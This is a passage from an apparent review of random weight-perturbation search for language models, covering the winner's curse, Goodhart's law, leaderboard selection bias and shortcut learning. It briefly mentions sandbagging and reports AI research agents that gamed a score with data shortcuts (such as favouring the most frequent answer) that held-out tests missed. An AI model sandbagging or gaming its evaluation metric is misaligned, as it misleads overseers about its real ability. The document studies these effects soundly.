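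The spread of correct votes matters as well as their number. Suppose 25 variants vote on the answers to two questions. If 20 are correct on the first and two on the second, the vote may get only the first right. If 11 are correct on each, it will probably get both right, although the variants' average accuracy is the same. Yoshihara and Hamade (2026), in *Modular Norm RandOpt*, found a similar effect when they adjusted the noise to suit each part of the network. On GSM8K, 25 of their variants did better than RandOpt with 300. They estimate that having more high scorers reduces the number of variants needed by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.8, and that most of the improvement came from a better spread of correct votes. In one of these comparisons, all 25 variants voted, so their ensemble involved no selection.

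### Guessing without changing the weights

Gan and Isola had already considered some less interesting explanations, including better formatting and sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability. They doubt that noise merely undoes sandbagging, because RandOpt also improved the base version of OLMo-3, whose published training data and methods include nothing intended to hold it back.

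In October 2026, Dufour and colleagues asked whether the noise needs to be in the weights. They use "perturb-select-vote" for any method that makes random variants, keeps the top scorers on a selection set and combines their answers by vote. RandOpt is the version that perturbs every weight. The team kept the selection and the vote, and made the perturbation smaller and smaller.

They first perturbed a single block, one of the network's repeated layers. On Countdown, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct solved 66.6% of the puzzles alone and 90.8% with perturbations to all its weights. Perturbing any one block recovered much of that gain, and perturbing any single component of the first block recovered at least 85% of it.

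Next they froze the whole model and changed only its output scores, called logits. Each variant draws one random number for every token in the vocabulary and adds it to that token's score at every step of every answer. The variant always picks the token with the highest total. For OLMo-3, the random numbers had a standard deviation of 2, so a token whose number was one standard deviation above average became about 7.4 times as likely relative to a token with an average number. This slightly skews the variant's word choices but leaves its internal computation exactly the same as the original's.

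On MATH-500, the original model scored 63.3%. With 1,000 variants and 50 votes, full-weight perturbation reached 74.7% and output perturbation 81.3%. Randomly sampling 50 answers from the unchanged model and taking a vote reached 77.7%.

Output perturbation's lead over full-weight perturbation is smaller in other comparisons. With 5,000 variants, the full-weight method reached 80.7%. Dufour and colleagues also ran both methods with Gan and Isola's code, prompts and shorter answer limit, using 5,000 variants each, and got 70.0% for full weights and 72.7% for outputs. In that experiment, they found no statistically significant difference between the methods in 22 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Output perturbation was better in three and worse in three. The evidence suggests that the two methods perform about equally well, which is enough for their argument because output perturbation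 cannot find an expert in weight space.

Gan and Isola had also tested sampling and voting, and found it weak. They report 66.8% for OLMo-3 on Countdown, barely above the original model. Dufour and colleagues got 92.0% using Gan and Isola's code with a sampling temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how often a model picks tokens other than the most likely one. Voting over nearly identical answers would barely improve on the original model, so the settings probably explain much of the gap between the two results.

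### When selection matters

Sampling with voting provides diversity without selection, so comparing it with perturb-select-vote roughly shows what selection adds. For OLMo-3 on MATH-500, output perturbation gained 18.0 points over the original model and sampling with voting gained 14.4, so selection can account for at most a small part of the improvement here.

The table shows Countdown accuracy under the original protocol, where weaker models depend more on selection.

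| Model | Original | Sampling and voting | Full-weight perturbation | Output perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.3 | 7.2 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 12.5 | 24.9 | 33.2 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 13.7 | 56.1 | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion | 66.6 | 92.0 | 91.8 | 91.6 |

When a weak model samples freely, its correct answers can be too rare to win a vote. Selection removes the worst variants before the vote. Its advantage depends on the model being weak at the particular task, since even the smallest Qwen model did better with sampling and voting than with either kind of perturbation on both GSM8K and MATH-500.

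Some of the benefit comes from choosing a suitable amount of noise. In a separate experiment with the 1.5-billion-weight model, sampling and voting reached 34.3% on Countdown at a temperature of 0.12, close to the 37.4% from full-weight perturbation. The output variants used six noise sizes, and for the Qwen models, selection mostly kept those with the least noise. A builder might get a good part of the same benefit by tuning the temperature carefully.

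Selection works only if a variant stays the same from one question to the next. Ordinary sampling draws new random numbers for every answer, so ranking samples by past success would be like ranking fair coins by how often they had landed heads. A variant with fixed noise does stay the same, so its record on the selection set can help predict how it will do on new questions. The next section discusses how much it helps.

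### What the objection leaves open

Dufour and colleagues show that the voting gains can arise without useful structure in the weights, in language models of up to seven billion weights. They do not rule out such structure. Gan and Isola measured density in models of up to 32 billion weights, and larger models may have nearby variants that no output bias can reproduce.

Part of the argument also depends on the noise being small. To a first approximation, a small change to the weights shifts the output scores in proportion, so adding noise to the weights indirectly adds noise to the outputs. Dufour and colleagues tested this approximation on fixed passages of text, at the places where noise changed the model's preferred token. It predicted 89.7% of the new choices at a standard deviation of 0.001, 75.9% at 0.002, 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. RandOpt's noise goes up to 0.003 and the density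 measurements used 0.005, so the approximation only partly describes RandOpt and is poor for the density measurements.

A further experiment supports their account more directly. If weight noise and output noise worked in different ways, using both should help more than using either alone. But in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and task, using both did no better than using the stronger method alone.

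They also tested whether the selected variants lie together in weight space. The noise patterns of the top 50 were no more alike than random pairs, and averaging the top variants' weights into one model raised Countdown accuracy only from 66.6% to 68.4%. Neither result is strong evidence against nearby experts. Zhang and colleagues pointed out in May that any two random patterns in a billion dimensions are almost perpendicular, so comparing pairs cannot reveal structure shared by a whole group. The average of 50 perpendicular patterns is only a seventh as long as each one, so the averaged model stays close to the original.

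Zhang and colleagues repeatedly split the top 50 variants into two halves and tested whether the main directions of variation in one half matched those in the other. The directions overlapped more than random ones would in all 25 combinations of model and task, but the halves shared a single average direction in only ten. This suggests that high-scoring variants have something in common in weight space, even if no single variant is much of an expert.

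Gan and Isola do not seem to have published a reply, though Dufour and colleagues thank Isola for feedback. On their project page, Gan and Isola say their core finding is that experts exist nearby. In their paper, they define an expert as any model that does well on a task's benchmark. By that definition, a frozen model with a lucky output bias is also an expert, so some of the dispute is about what "expert" should mean.

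### Wide regions

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (November 2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić offered an explanation of where random guesses succeed. They froze each model and trained only one list of numbers per layer, adding the same list to the layer's output for every input. This constant shift raised average accuracy across 18 models and 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%, about the same as a standard fine-tuning method that trains far more numbers. They conclude that the original model already has the ability and needs only such a shift to use it.

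An actualizing region is the set of pushes that bring out a particular behaviour. Gröger and colleagues measured its width by varying the strength and direction of a trained push and recording where it kept at least half its effect. A random change to the weights should land in a wide region more often than in a narrow one.

They then made 300 random variants at each of several noise sizes, selected the best 20 and tested those on new examples. Variants counted as experts if they still answered fluently and beat the original by at least ten points. On GSM8K, the search found experts in 12 of 18 models. On nine other behaviours, such as answering in French or copying the input, it found them in only 12 of 162 combinations of model and behaviour. Across quarters of these combinations, ordered from the narrowest regions to the widest, the success rates were 0%, 3%, 10% and 17%. So width helps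 predict where guessing works, but guessing usually failed even in wide regions.

The experts on GSM8K made up 87% of the selected variants for a Qwen model with three billion weights and 12% for one with 27 billion, so they did not always become more common with size. The larger model may have had little room to gain ten points.

A fixed bias on the output scores is also a constant push, so this account is partly compatible with that of Dufour and colleagues. But Gröger and colleagues also switched the changes made by fine-tuning on and off. The changes kept 83% of their benefit when active only while the model read the question, and 12% when active only while it wrote the answer. An output bias can act only during the answer. Either fine-tuning and output noise help in different ways, or the difference comes from the tasks, since an output bias can influence many more tokens in a long mathematical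 solution.

### Looking for one good variant

Random guessing is poor at providing a single model that answers once, which is what most builders want. Yoshihara and Hamade compared their improved version of RandOpt with an ordinary evolution strategy, allowing each 3,000 variants of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The best single guess reached 16.2% on Countdown and 64.4% on GSM8K, while the evolution strategy's model reached 35.7% and 73.1%. With 25 votes, guessing reached 39.1% and 74.4%. Going from 100 variants to 3,000 hardly helped the vote, which had already reached 38.4% and 74.2% with 100.

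A more careful search for a single variant has brought modest gains. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) restricted the search to 64 random directions and used Bayesian optimisation to choose each guess. With 200 guesses, this method matched or beat the best single variant from 1,000 RandOpt guesses in most settings. On Countdown, it scored 9.3% against RandOpt's 6.8% with the smallest Qwen model. With the two larger models, the differences were well within the variation between runs (15.1% against 14.6%, and 19.7% against 18.9%). On MATH-500, the variants it chose did worse than the original model.

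One of its ten runs on the three-billion-weight model found a variant that solved 34.5% of the Countdown puzzles. Later runs found nothing as good, even when they searched the same 64 directions. So strong variants exist near the original weights, but a high density of slight improvements does not make the strong ones easy to find. Lžičař makes a similar distinction between density and ease of discovery in *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*. In that audit, which tested a seven-billion-weight model on Countdown, searches along a few fixed directions beat the unrestricted search in two comparisons and lost in two.

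Builders can also turn the ensemble into one model. Gan and Isola fine-tuned the original model on answers from the top 50 variants, using about 2% as much compute as the search. On GSM8K, this raised the 1.5-billion-weight model's score from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the ensemble's 76.4%. But fine-tuning uses gradients, so the method no longer relies on random guessing alone.

Zhang and colleagues combine 500 noise patterns into one update without using gradients. They give more weight to patterns that score well and agree with the others, and accept the update only if it also helps on separate examples. They then repeat the search from the updated weights, whereas RandOpt does not move the weights and guess again. On average, this recovered more than half of the gain from 50 votes, and it raised Llama's Countdown score from 10.8% to 42.3% with one answer per puzzle.

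## Why does the best-scoring variant usually disappoint?

The variant that scores highest on a selection set usually scores lower on new questions. Zhang and colleagues' top-ranked Llama variant, for instance, did no better on new Countdown puzzles than the original model. This can happen even when no one makes a mistake, because every score is partly luck and the highest of many scores tends to belong to a lucky variant.

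### Choosing the highest score also chooses luck

A variant's score is its intended quality plus an error:

score = quality + error

A variant's quality here means the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Its score can differ from its quality because it is tested on only a few of them. Even if this error averages zero for every variant, the winner's score is too high on average, because a variant is more likely to win when the error raises its score.

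How much of the winner's lead is real depends on how widely quality and error vary. Suppose both follow bell curves across the population, independently of each other, with variances Q and E. The scores then have variance Q + E. To predict quality from a score, we need the fraction h that makes "quality − h × score" unrelated to the score. The covariance of that difference with the score is Q − h(Q + E), which is zero when h = Q/(Q + E). For normal variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so the difference has the same average at every score. A variant that scores one point higher is therefore h points better on average. Measured from the population average,

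expected true advantage = score advantage × Q ÷ (Q + E)

This holds for the winner too, because when errors are independent, the other variants' scores contain no information about its quality. Plant and animal breeders use the same equation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) draws this link explicitly.

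A search might score 1,000 variants on 200 questions each, where the variants' true accuracy averages 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The error in each score has a standard deviation of about √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200), or 3.2 points. The variances are 4 for true accuracy and 10.5 for error, so the scores have a standard deviation of √14.5, or 3.8 points. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should score about 12.3 points above average, at 82%. Only 4/14.5 of that lead comes from higher true accuracy, so the winner is about 3.4 points better than average and should score about 73% on new questions.

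The search still helped, since 73% is better than 70%. But the best variant in the population is probably about 6.5 points above average, so selection captured only about half of the available gain. The winner's lead is also weak evidence that the variants differ at all, because the winner would still score 10.5 points above average if all 1,000 were equally good.

A bigger population raises the winner's score more than its true ability. With a million variants, the winner's measured lead would grow to 18.5 points but its true advantage only to 5.1, so the shortfall on new questions would rise from about 9 points to 13.

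### When every variant answers the same questions

The calculation above treats the errors as independent, as if each variant had its own 200 questions. In practice all variants answer the same ones, and copies of one parent tend to find the same questions easy. Part of the error is then common to all of them:

score = quality + shared error + individual error

The shared error raises or lowers every score together, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Using the same questions for every variant therefore improves the choice. Suppose the shared error accounts for four fifths of the error variance in the example. The individual error then has a variance of 2.1, and the winner leads by 8.0 points instead of 12.3, of which 5.2 are real.

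The winner's raw score is still not trustworthy, because the shared error in this example has a standard deviation of 2.9 points and can raise or lower the score. In one of the merging experiments described earlier, even the unmodified base model scored much lower on the test set than on the selection set. Comparing the winner with its parent on the same questions removes much of this error, at least in the first round.

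Hu and Tang tested the normal model on searches in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. Each round produces four rewrites, and the search keeps the best one if it outscores the current instruction. Between 44 and 60% of the error variance in a rewrite's measured gain was specific to that rewrite, and the rest was shared among rewrites. They scored every rewrite on 600 extra questions, chose winners using some of those questions and measured their leads on the others. When they used 16 questions to choose the winner, between 1% and 51% of its lead survived on the others, depending on the language model and task. The normal model's predictions of the fraction that would survive were off by 0.06 on average. It overestimated this fraction where a few rewrites were disastrous, because such failures widen the spread in quality without making the good rewrites easier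 to tell apart.

Most searches reuse the same selection set in every round. When the winner of one round becomes the parent in the next, its score is still inflated by the same chance error. A new variant has to beat that inflated score, so the search may reject real improvements and keep a parent that was merely lucky. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. They found signs of it but could not isolate its effect on the final model.

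In a study with a design fixed in advance, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the 16 questions reused during the search than on 600 held-out questions. When the search used 256 questions, this inflation was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, a task of sorting bank customers' queries, searches with 16 questions raised the score on those questions by 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it began, a difference within the margin of error.

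Drawing new questions every round prevents lock-in, but a search can then accept one bad change after another. Suppose every mutation lowers true accuracy by one point, and the measured difference from the parent has an independent random error of 3.2 points. With four offspring per round, at least one scores higher than its parent in 85% of rounds. The search accepts that offspring and records a gain, although true accuracy has fallen by one point.

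The same inflation affects tools that developers already use. GEPA is a program that evolves a model's instructions and returns the version with the best validation score. When Hu and Tang gave it 16 validation questions from Banking77, the validation score rose by 18.8 points, but held-out accuracy rose by only 1.2. When they restarted GEPA from its own best instructions, it reported a further gain of 25 points, of which 4.1 were real. These figures concern GEPA's internal scores. Its developers' published results came from separate test sets.

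### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts described this problem long before anyone evolved language models. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a manager who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. If three projects are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen project will fall short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

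Choosing correctly most of the time doesn't prevent disappointment. If the true values are one unit apart, the manager picks the best project 73% of the time, yet the expected shortfall is still 0.54. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation mistake that led the original paper to report a shortfall of only 0.22.

The Bayesian correction shrinks each estimate towards the value expected before testing. In the example with 1,000 variants and independent errors, it cuts every lead to 28% of its size. This gives the builder a realistic forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged. Shrinkage can change which variant wins only when some scores are noisier than others, for instance when the search tests promising variants on more questions.

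Machine-learning researchers usually call the same effect overfitting, a word that normally refers to weights adapting to quirks of the training examples. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that it also happens when developers choose among models, even if no model trained on the selection data. They argue that low variance in the selection score matters at least as much as lack of bias. Suppose a test overstates every variant in our example by five points but has a random error of only one point. Its winner would be 5.8 points better than average, compared with 3.4 for the unbiased test with its error of 3.2. The bias cancels when the search compares variants because it is equal for all of them, so only the random error can lead the search to pick the wrong one.

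### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that are now called Goodhart's law.

In regressional Goodhart, a variant's score is its true quality plus some error, so selecting for high scores also selects for error that raises the score. Every measure that isn't exact has this problem. In the simple case where quality and error are both normally distributed, the effect is fairly mild, because variants with higher scores are still better on average.

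Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relation between score and goal changes at extreme scores. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Similarly, a language model's answers might improve as they get shorter within the range that builders have seen, but leave out necessary steps when they get shorter still. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart. Data from ordinary variants can be enough to estimate random error, but may not show that the relation changes at more extreme scores.

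Causal Goodhart results from acting on something that is correlated with the goal but doesn't produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a score may reward length. Making a model write longer answers then raises the score without adding information.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims, such as a company that submits models to a public ranking. In a well-known and possibly invented story from colonial India, officials paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. A single round of mutation and selection over random noise in a model's weights involves no such party, but it can still go wrong through the regressional and extremal mechanisms alone.

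### Why extreme errors are worse than ordinary ones

So far the errors have followed a bell curve, where very large values are extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved how heavy-tailed errors affect the average quality of everything that scores above a threshold as the threshold rises without limit.

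If the error is independent of quality and has sufficiently light tails, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the variants that pass rises without limit as the passing score rises. If the error is instead heavy-tailed, and the tail of quality is light enough by comparison, their average quality eventually falls back to that of the unselected population, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

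When quality and error both follow bell curves, a very high score most likely comes from fairly high quality plus fairly high error, because either one alone would have to be extremely large to produce it. When the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score more likely comes from one enormous error than from two moderate contributions, so it is weak evidence of high quality.

Suppose the same 1,000 variants, still with independent errors, are judged on a score with no upper limit, such as a program's speed. The error still has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, but it now follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed. The winner typically scores about 22 points above average, but its true quality is less than one point above average. With a million variants, its expected true advantage drops below a tenth of a point. Under normal error, the same increase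 in variants raised that advantage from 3.4 points to 5.1. Past a certain score, a higher score even predicts lower quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes this negative correlation among the top scores as a strong form of Goodhart's law, and finds only a very weak form when the error is normal.

Keeping a variant close to the original model, as measured by KL divergence, doesn't necessarily prevent misleading scores. Suppose one in a billion billion of the original model's answers gets a reward of a million because of a scoring error. A variant that gives this answer once in 100,000 attempts has an average reward 10 points higher, yet its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.0003. The quality of its other answers is unchanged.

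It is unclear how often real scores have such tails. Accuracy on a fixed set of questions can't be strictly heavy-tailed, because it stops at 100%. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are networks trained to predict human ratings, and found rewards broadly consistent with light tails, though one test, on random text, was ambiguous. They warn that other rewards may be heavy-tailed, as financial returns are known to be.

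Even light-tailed error doesn't guarantee that the top-scoring variant is good, because the theorem also requires the error to be independent of quality. In a counterexample from the same paper, quality follows a standard bell curve. Variants within one standard deviation of average get a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored exactly, so the error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from the near-average variants, because they can score 6 with an error of about three standard deviations, while any other variant needs a quality six standard deviations above average. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why true performance fell under heavy optimisation in earlier experiments, even though the reward models tested look light-tailed.

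### Retesting the winners

Retesting the selected variants directly measures how much their scores drop. Gröger and colleagues did this when they searched 18 models for experts. On GSM8K, they scored each batch of 300 random variants on 32 problems and retested the top 20 on 64 others. Scores on 32 problems are very noisy. For a model with 70% accuracy and independent errors, luck alone would put the top 20 about 16 points above the average variant.

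Averaged across the 18 models, a fifth of the selected variants still beat the original by at least ten points on the new problems. The share was 87% in two models and 68% in a third, but no more than 3% in ten others. On the nine other behaviours tested, the share averaged 1.3%.

Some of the other four fifths may have truly improved. A variant with a true gain of eight points would usually miss the ten-point bar, and a retest on 64 problems has a random error of nearly six points. Still, the result shows that a place in the top 20 is an unreliable sign of a large improvement, and that how reliable it is depends heavily on the model.

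Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, ran a similar test on a larger scale, using public rankings. They repeatedly split the tasks of 14 language-model benchmarks in half, ranked the models on one half and rescored the leader on the other. The leader's average score differed by 2.4 points between the halves. They estimated that the top score on the full benchmarks, which have twice as many tasks, was 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. The two largest overstatements were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

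Two systems shared the lead on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, with a score of 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score was 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The tasks could not clearly separate the top 13 of the 173 systems.

### Publishing only the best of many

A ranking becomes even less reliable when companies can choose which results to reveal. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site had let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the best, without telling the public about this policy. Meta tested 27 private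 variants in a single month before the release of Llama 4.

If 27 variants were equally good and a company published the highest score, that score would be about two standard errors too high on average. A rival that submitted one model would have no such advantage. Meta's variants were presumably not equally good, so some of the benefit of testing them would have been real. Singh and colleagues used simulations and their own submissions to show that choosing the best of several variants can raise a company's rating.

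Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking, and they disclose this. They also credit the site's organisers with building a valuable public resource. Hiding the losing scores is especially harmful because readers who don't know how many variants a company tried can't estimate how much of the best score is due to luck.

### The reassuring record of reused test sets

In theory, repeated use of one test set can be far more misleading than choosing a single winner. If 1,000 variants guess at random on 10,000 yes-or-no questions, the best one will score about 51.6%. But if we reverse all the answers of every variant that scores below half, then take a majority vote of the whole population, the vote will score about 60% on the same questions and still be no better than chance on new ones. Each variant's score contains a little information about the correct answers,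 and the vote combines it.

Developers seem to do much less damage than this in practice. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy on the new ImageNet images fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models ranked in nearly the same order, and gains on the old test set corresponded to even larger gains on the new one. If years of selection had mainly rewarded luck, the newest and highest-scoring models should have lost the most. The researchers concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were somewhat harder.

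*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants could check their entries repeatedly against a public test set, but a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Comparing scores on the two sets showed little evidence of substantial overfitting.

The score-plus-error model suggests two reasons why the leader's score may be only slightly too high. Competing models tend to fail on the same examples, so they share much of their error, and shared error cancels in the ranking. They also differ a good deal in quality, so few are close enough to the top to win by luck. On SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues estimated that the leader's score was 0.9 points too high. If the 173 systems had been equally good, with independent errors, it would have been about 4.9 points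 too high.

A search over variants doesn't guarantee either condition. Random copies of one parent may differ very little in quality, so a small error in one copy's score can decide the winner. Selection sets are also much smaller than the test sets in the older studies. At 75% accuracy, ImageNet's 50,000 images leave a random error of about 0.2 percentage points, while the 50 to 200 questions common in model merging leave an error of three to six points. Consistent with this, Hu and Tang found large inflation with 16 questions and much less with 256. The good record of large benchmarks is therefore little reason to trust a winning score from a small selection set. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) demonstrates that checking the winner on separate data of the same kind will not remove the disappointment if the test differs systematically from real use.

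## What goes wrong when fitness means matching a task distribution?

Most searches over language models use average accuracy on a sample of tasks as the fitness. Testing the winning variant on new questions will usually reveal if it won by luck, but often won't reveal if it won by a shortcut, because the shortcut works on the new questions too.

Suppose the sample contains several kinds of task. If the first kind makes up a share p₁ of the sample and a variant gets a fraction a₁ of those tasks right, and so on for the others, then

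fitness = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + …

Each kind of task counts in proportion to how common it is, however much harm a mistake would do.

Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants a model to check whether prescribed doses are safe. The selection set has 200 prescriptions, 170 of them safe and 30 dangerous. Variant A checks the doses, and classifies 145 of the safe ones and 25 of the dangerous ones correctly. Variant B labels every dose safe. Both get 170 out of 200 right, or 85%, so the search ranks them equally, and it would have ranked B higher if A had made one more mistake.

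A is better than B because missing a dangerous dose is much worse than querying a safe one, and because the mixture of prescriptions can change. B would be as good as A if all mistakes were equally bad and the mixture stayed the same. On a ward where half the doses are dangerous, A would still score about 84% and B only 50%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class instead of on each example, gives the same two figures for the original 200 prescriptions.

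Very rare tasks may not count at all. If one prescription in 1,000 is for a patient with a particular liver disease, there is an 82% chance that a sample of 200 prescriptions includes no such patient. In that case, how a variant handles those patients cannot affect its fitness.

### Naming the commonest reaction

Dufour and colleagues found something very like Variant B when they applied perturb-select-vote to a chemistry test. The test, called USPTO after the patent office, uses reactions from US patents. Given the starting chemicals and the product, the model assigns each reaction to one of ten classes, such as oxidations or reactions that form carbon–carbon bonds. One class accounts for 31.9% of the test examples, so a program that always chooses that class scores 31.9%.

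The Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights originally scored 6.3%, which is worse than guessing evenly among the ten classes. Random weight noise, selection and voting raised this to 24.9%, but the ensemble predicted the most common class on 76% of the examples. Always predicting that class would have scored 31.9%. Predicting it on a random 76% of the examples would have contributed 24.2 points, and guessing evenly among the other nine classes on the rest would have added about 1.8. That total of 26.0% is higher than the ensemble's score, so the score is no evidence of any knowledge of chemistry.

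In a larger search with 5,000 variants and Gan and Isola's code, weight noise and output noise each brought the 1.5-billion-weight model to exactly 31.9%. Each also brought the three-billion-weight model to 31.9%, from a start of 7.0%. The smallest Qwen model started at 31.9% and stayed there. These matches strongly suggest that the ensembles output the same class every time.

Random search can easily find this shortcut. Output noise gives each variant a fixed preference for some class numbers. If the noise is strong enough to override the model's own preferences, roughly one variant in ten should favour the most common class over all others. A population of 1,000 would then contain about a hundred such variants, twice as many as are needed for the vote.

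Gradient-based training may have found it too. In Gan and Isola's experiments, PPO, GRPO and an evolution strategy all brought the 1.5-billion-weight model to between 31.8% and 32.0%. But their original model scored 30.2%, far above the 6.3% that Dufour and colleagues measured, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. GRPO brought the three-billion-weight model to 49.7%, which no constant answer could achieve.

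Plain accuracy can also mislead a builder when a model has learned something. On OLMo-3, with seven billion weights, weight noise gave 39.4% accuracy and output noise gave 42.7%. But balanced accuracy was higher for weight noise, at 29.7% against 26.7%, because the output-noise ensemble predicted the most common class more often. A builder choosing by accuracy would have picked output noise, which was worse at telling reactions apart. Because this compares two search methods, it doesn't show whether selection lowered the original model's balanced accuracy.

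### When changing the answer frequencies helps

Shifting a model's answers towards certain classes is sometimes a real repair. Dufour and colleagues tested this on images, using a frozen vision model with 6.7 billion weights and a simple classifier trained on its output. They corrected the classifier by adding a fixed number to its score for each class:

correction = log(true frequency of the class) − log(frequency with which the classifier names it)

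The correction multiplies a class's probability, relative to the others, by its true frequency divided by its predicted frequency. If a class makes up 25% of the images but the classifier predicts it for only 10%, its relative probability rises by a factor of 2.5. With two classes, the correction only moves the threshold for choosing one over the other.

They compared this formula with searches that added random noise to the vision model's weights or to the classifier's scores. The last three columns give the change in percentage points.

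| Test and measure | Original classifier | Weight noise | Output noise | Frequency formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group | 78.9% | +0.3 | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| FMoW, accuracy in the worst region | 35.1% | +1.0 | +6.2 | +3.7 |
| ImageNet, balanced accuracy | 88.4% | 0.0 | −0.2 | not applicable |

The task in Waterbirds is to tell whether a photograph shows a water bird or a land bird. The training photographs usually show water birds against water and land birds against land, so a classifier can rely on the background. The task in FMoW is to identify what a satellite image shows, and the test images differ from the training images. In both cases the classifier had learned answer frequencies that were wrong for the group in question, and the formula moved them closer to the right ones. Nothing improved the results on the ImageNet test, which had no such mismatch.

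Plain accuracy on USPTO allowed a constant answer to win. A search that selects on the score of the worst group prevents this, because always answering "land bird" would score zero on any group made up of water birds.

The formula also stops at a class's true frequency, while selection for accuracy can go well past it. The USPTO ensemble predicted the most common class for 76% of the examples, although only 31.9% belonged to it, so the formula would have cut that class's relative probability to 0.42 of its previous value. This would lower the accuracy of a model that can't tell the classes apart, so selection for accuracy would favor overpredicting the most common class. Such a model would score 31.9% by always predicting that class, but only about 15% by guessing each class at random with the right frequency, if the other nine classes were equally common.

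The correction requires the builder to know the true frequencies for the group concerned and to measure them again if they change.

### A gain in format or in mathematics?

Gan and Isola measured how much of the gain on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, came from formatting. They made 3,000 variants of a Qwen model with three billion weights and combined the answers of the best 50 by vote on 1,319 test problems. They then classified the results by comparing them with the original model's answers. The ensemble got 86.7% of the problems right.

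On 12.3% of the problems, the original model had given a wrong number and the ensemble gave the right one. On another 19.0%, the original had found the right number but failed the strict answer checker, for instance because it hadn't put the number after the required marker. On 0.7%, the original was right and the ensemble was wrong. These figures imply that the original scored about 56% under the strict checker, and that it had already found the right number on three fifths of the problems where only the ensemble's answer was accepted.

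Gan and Isola call the 12.3% a reasoning gain, but it measures corrected final answers, and the vote alone may account for some of those. The share due to format may also be smaller in their headline results, where the same original model scores 79.8% and the ensemble 87.1%. Those scores suggest more lenient grading.

Some of the format gain was a real improvement, since the prompt told the model where to put its final answer.

 

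The format gain matters more when a search has to choose a single variant. A variant that gains 19 points by fixing its format beats one that gains 12 by solving more problems, even though the second is better at mathematics. The builder could probably have gotten much of the format gain without a search, by relaxing the checker or adding a worked example to the prompt.

### Why held-out questions can miss a shortcut

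A held-out set normally comes from the same source as the selection set, so it has the same mixture of tasks. Always naming the most common reaction scores about 31.9% on any new sample with that mixture, and Variant B averages 85% on new prescriptions from the same pharmacy. Adding more held-out questions would only make the measurements of these scores more precise.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes a recent experiment with the Automated Alignment Researcher, a system in which AI agents look for better training methods by hill climbing on a score. The agents found shortcuts in the data, such as favouring the most frequent answer in mathematics and grouping the coding examples by which language model had written them. These shortcuts also worked on the held-out examples, so they couldn't be detected from the held-out score. Akhbari is summarising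 another team's work and gives no figures for the size of the effect.

A shortcut can cause trouble even if it only scores as well as the real skill. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. These models may behave very differently in other settings, and the held-out score gives no reason to prefer one to another.

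Fifty copies of an image classifier, trained identically except for the random seed, averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If those scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would typically be about 11 points apart. A copy's standard score was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated images, so choosing the copy with the best standard score would be close to choosing at random for accuracy on pixelated images. When the images' brightness was changed instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

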